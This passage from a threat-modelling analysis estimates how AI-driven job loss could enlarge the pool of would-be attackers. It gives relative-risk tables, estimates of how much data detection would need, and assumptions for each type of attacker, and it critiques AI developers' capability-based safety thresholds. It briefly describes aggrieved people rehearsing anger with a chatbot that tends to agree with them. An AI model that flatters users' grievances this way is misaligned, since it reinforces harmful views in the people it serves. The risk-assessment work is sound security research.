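Nobody knows how many people have those skills. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates for American universities, one of 6,000 to 10,000 people and the other of 40 to 70. She is unusual in writing that large economic shifts could create more disgruntled people with an interest in biological weapons, but she does not estimate how many. The biosecurity practitioners she interviewed think that almost anyone who wants to do harm would choose a simpler weapon. If they are right, growth in the number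 of people who want to carry out attacks would mostly lead to attacks with simpler weapons.

### Whether developers' frameworks hold the number constant

AI developers mostly set safety thresholds by what a model can do, so an increase in the number of attackers would not trigger them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' thresholds for cyber attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, however many people want to carry them out. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold.

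Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attackers, so more attackers could in principle bring a model over the threshold. But the wording does not mention the number of attackers, and a company that tested only the model would not notice if that number changed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues more generally that capability scores often don't capture how attackers behave.

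The frameworks therefore leave out the number of would-be attackers, which in practice has much the same result as assuming it stays constant. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them if that number grows. If it doubled, safeguards would have to halve the share of would-be attackers who succeed just to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

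Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds based on expected harm, calculated as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm. An estimate of the effect of job loss would go into the number of attempts. In their illustrative figures, attempts increase only because AI helps attackers.

### How much job loss would add

The table shows how much the pool grows for different values of d, the share of people displaced, and R, their relative risk, using the earlier formula 1 + d(R − 1). An R of 1.23 matches the rise in prosecutions in Brazil, and 2 and 7 are the ends of the rough range for US mass attackers in the month after they left a job.

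| Share displaced (d) | R = 1.23 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 7 | R = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.15% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 20% | 40% | 120% | 200% |

With the Brazilian figure, the pool would grow by less than 5 per cent even if a fifth of all work were lost. Doubling the pool when a tenth of people lose their work would require an R of 11, well above anything in the eight cases. Labour statistics can give a rough value for d, but nobody has measured R for terrorism. The pool's growth depends on R − 1, which is 26 times as large at the top of the American range as in Brazil.

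Current job losses are at or below the low end of the table's range. The 142,000 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equal about 0.06 per cent of adults. They would enlarge the pool by 0.01 per cent if R were 1.23 and by 0.3 per cent if R were 7. If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which is surely an overestimate, the increases would be 0.14 and 3.6 per cent.

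The value of d should be the share of people whose risk is still raised, which can be much larger than the share who lose their jobs in one year. In Brazil, the extra crime lasted all four years that researchers could follow. If 2 per cent of people lost their jobs each year and the effect lasted four years, d would be close to 8 per cent. A modeller should also count only job losses above the usual number, because the base rate already includes the effect of ordinary layoffs.

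A tenfold rise in the share of people able to attack would outweigh most of these figures. It would turn one attack a year into ten, and 1.15 per cent growth in the pool would then add only another 0.1. If a tenth of people were displaced, R would have to be 91 for job loss alone to have as large an effect.

The number of motivated people and the ease of attacks still multiply, so each additional person adds more risk as attacks become easier. In Righetti's model, doubling the share of people who would try an attack raises the yearly risk of an epidemic by about 0.15 percentage points without AI coaching and by about one point with it.

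A model should also not treat d and ability as independent, because the same advances in AI could raise both. Suppose AI progress has an even chance of stalling and changing nothing. Otherwise, it enlarges the pool of people who want to attack by 40 per cent and makes ten times as many people able to attack. On average, there would be 7.5 times as many attacks, but averaging each change separately and multiplying the results would give only 6.6 times as many.

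### Adding skill

The people who lose their work may be more capable than average. Suppose the displaced 5 per cent were already three times as likely as everyone else to be able to carry out an attack. They would then make up 13.6 per cent of capable people:

(0.05 × 3) ÷ (0.05 × 3 + 0.95) = 0.136

With an R of 1.23, the number of capable attackers grows by about 3.1 per cent (0.136 × 0.23) instead of 1.15 per cent. If AI made everyone equally capable, the displaced would again be 5 per cent of capable people, and growth would fall back to 1.15 per cent.

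The lower percentage is not reassuring, because it applies to a larger total. If AI brought everyone up to the level of the skilled workers, the number of capable attackers would nearly triple before anybody lost a job. It would also matter less who had lost work. Layoffs of chemists or network engineers would deserve special attention in the first situation but not in the second.

### What the simple formula leaves out

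The formula assumes that losing work affects only the person who loses it. In Brazil, prosecutions also rose among sons who lived with a laid-off parent, by 18 per cent, although that estimate is uncertain. If each displaced person had one relative whose risk rose by 18 per cent, the growth at a d of 5 per cent would be about 2 per cent instead of 1.15 per cent.

Layoffs could add more attackers through their effect on whole towns than through their effect on families. Suppose another 30 per cent of the population lived in places with many layoffs, and that this made them just 5 per cent more likely to become attackers. They would add 1.5 per cent to the pool of attackers, which is more than the people who had lost their jobs would add.

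The figures on Islamic State suggest that high unemployment may also make people with jobs more likely to join. In the countries nearest Syria, unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent, and each additional percentage point was associated with 16 per cent more recruits. Even if every recruit had been unemployed, the increase in the number of unemployed people would by itself have added only about 10 per cent more recruits. The other possible explanations for the gap are that the estimate is too high or that something else caused both unemployment and recruitment.

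Imitation multiplies the number of attacks but does not necessarily change the percentage increase caused by job losses, because it applies equally to attacks that would have happened anyway. If each attack inspires k others on average, and each of those does the same, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the original number. A change in k is more serious, because a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase attacks by 14 per cent even if nobody else lost a job. Public approval of a particular attack or heavy publicity could cause such a rise, so the attitudes of millions of people who have lost nothing may matter more than the number of layoffs.

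A threat model needs a separate estimate of skill for organised groups, but not for lone attackers, because groups can turn volunteers away and choose better ones in a slump.

R can also change over time. Arrests in Brazil jumped by 36 per cent among men who had used up their benefits. If 5 per cent of a population lost its benefits at once and responded in the same way, the pool would grow by 1.8 per cent within weeks of the benefits ending, perhaps months after the layoffs. People who never get hired usually have no such benefits, so the effect on them would not be delayed.

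Finally, a few would-be attackers are far more dangerous than the average one. An insider who can still log in may be as dangerous to a network as dozens of outsiders, and a count of the national pool doesn't show this difference.

### Why the effect would be hard to see

The Secret Service counted about 35 mass attacks a year in the United States. A 5 per cent rise would mean 1.75 more a year, far less than the yearly count varies by chance. The table shows how many years of data researchers would need both before and after the rise for the difference to reach two standard deviations, if attacks happened independently.

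| True rise in attacks | Extra attacks a year | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15% | 0.4 | About 1,700 |
| 5% | 1.75 | About 90 |
| 20% | 7 | About 6 |
| 50% | 17.5 | About 1 |

Even with 90 years of data, a rise of exactly this size would reach two standard deviations only about half the time. Imitation would make the counts more erratic, so the rise would take longer to detect. Many other things would also change in 90 years. If job losses from AI are raising the number of attacks by a few per cent, nobody will be able to tell from the national total, and a flat total would not be evidence that the effect is absent.

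Comparing attackers with similar people would reveal an effect of job loss much sooner than tracking the total number of attacks. Suppose that 10 per cent of comparable people had lost work in the past year and that losing work doubled their risk of carrying out an attack. Among 180 attackers, the number in the Secret Service's five-year study, about 33 would have lost work, compared with 18 if job loss had no effect, a gap of more than three standard deviations. The same doubling would raise the total number of attacks by only 10 per cent, and detecting that rise would take about 24 years of data on each side of the comparison.

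The comparison is incomplete because employment status is unknown for nearly half of the attackers in that study. Even a complete comparison would not prove that job loss caused the attacks.

### Assumptions for each type of attacker

A single value of R would hide most of what the cases show. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends estimating uplift separately for lone actors, organised groups and insiders. Lone actors mainly gain information and still have to do the physical work, groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get around safeguards. The effect of job loss also differs between types of attacker.

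The central values below are best guesses for a moderate wave of job losses, in which 5 per cent of people are displaced. The stress values assume that 20 per cent are displaced. They are set high to test whether police, employers and hospitals could cope, not to forecast what will happen.

| Type of attacker | Central R | Growth at d = 5% | Stress R | Growth at d = 20% | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
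| Impulsive | 1.3 | 1.5% | 3 | 40% | Homicide after layoffs in Brazil |
| Organised | 1.2 | 1% | 3 | 40% | Palestinian and Islamic State recruits |
| Insider | 2 | 5% | 10 | 180% | US sabotage cases |
| Anti-AI | 1.5 | 2.5% | 5 | 80% | Judgement, with no known cases |

Impulsive attackers include most people who shoot strangers or colleagues over a personal grievance. Their central value is close to the 32 per cent rise in homicide prosecutions in Brazil. The stress value is high, since even a risk seven times the usual level in the month after a job loss and 1.3 times for the next eleven months would average only 1.8 times the usual risk over the year. From a baseline of 35 US mass attacks a year, the central case adds about one attack every two years, and the stress case adds 14 a year.

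Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger from AI depends on whom the tools help most. The typical US mass shooter has no special expertise or resources, and guns require little skill, so a threat model can leave ability unchanged for shootings. For attacks that are difficult now, it should give ability a separate, much larger multiplier.

The values for organised groups apply to volunteers, and only where a violent group is already recruiting. Because the group can turn people away, the central case assumes no increase in attacks, but it does assume slightly more capable attackers. The stress case assumes that the group accepts everyone and that the skilled share of its attackers doubles.

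For insiders, d should be the share of people with sensitive access who lose their job, rank or influence, regardless of the wider economy. The values are little better than guesses. Nearly half of the known saboteurs acted after losing a job, which suggests a high R. But most of them had resigned or been fired after a conflict, which suggests a lower R for people who lose their work to AI.

A threat model needs two assumptions about growth in the number of attackers motivated by hostility to AI. One is how many job loss will add, for which there is no direct evidence. The other is how many will be added for reasons unrelated to work, such as fear of extinction or anger about a data centre. As far as anyone knows, the 2026 incidents involved only motives unrelated to work, so a stress test should at least double the number of attackers motivated by hostility to AI before adding any effect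 of job loss.

### Indicators to watch

Announced layoffs get the most attention, but they are a poor guide to R, and many of the people they cover soon find other work. Several other measures would show earlier whether the central assumptions are too low:

- The share of attackers who had recently lost work, compared with people of the same age, sex and education. Police and researchers would have to record employment in every case, including cases where the attacker never mentioned a job.
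- The number of people who have run out of benefits or never qualified for them.
- Job losses among experienced workers with rare technical skills or sensitive access. Young office workers have been the most affected so far.
- How often former employees' accounts remain open after they leave, which employers can check for themselves.
- Threats and attacks against AI companies and local officials, counted in the same way each year.
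- Approval of specific acts of violence, rather than of violence in general.
- Trials of AI uplift that report results separately for beginners and trained people.

If the first measure showed that job loss was three times as common among attackers as among similar people who had not attacked anyone, the central value for impulsive attackers would clearly be too low. A rise in the number of people without benefits would be a reason to expect more theft and assault, but only weak evidence of more terrorism.

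### Job loss as a threat indicator

Michael Varga, a former US Army counterintelligence agent, argues in HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* that security agencies should treat job losses from AI as a strategic threat indicator, alongside the economic shocks, political polarisation and effects of foreign wars they already track. The first people affected are often young graduates in debt whose lives fall far short of what they expected. Some may blame AI companies, and others may blame immigrants or the government and rehearse their anger in private with a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

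Varga overstates the research when he writes that it consistently identifies relative deprivation as the predictor of violence. Studies of deprivation and terrorism contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. He also has a commercial interest because he developed a system that detects harmful behaviour in conversations with AI. But he does not treat graduates or critics of AI as dangerous. In HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, he writes that legitimate criticism of AI is not extremism and that recent incidents do not prove a unified movement exists.

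The best reason to use job loss as an indicator is that it gives early warning. Governments publish employment figures every month, and benefits usually run out some time after a layoff. A government that expected a wave of layoffs could extend benefits before they ran out, or give threat-assessment teams more staff. Those measures would be worth considering even at the central values, because better benefits would help people who were never going to hurt anyone.

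Job loss is useless for identifying dangerous people. At the invented base rate of 2 motivated attackers per million, even the stress value of 10 would make only 20 in a million displaced people motivated attackers. Police attention to the unemployed could also make them less willing to ask for help, and would give some of them a new grievance.

Agencies should use job loss to plan for regions and whole populations, but leave it out of judgements about individuals. When employers lay people off, they can close all of those people's accounts at the same time, without guessing who is angry.
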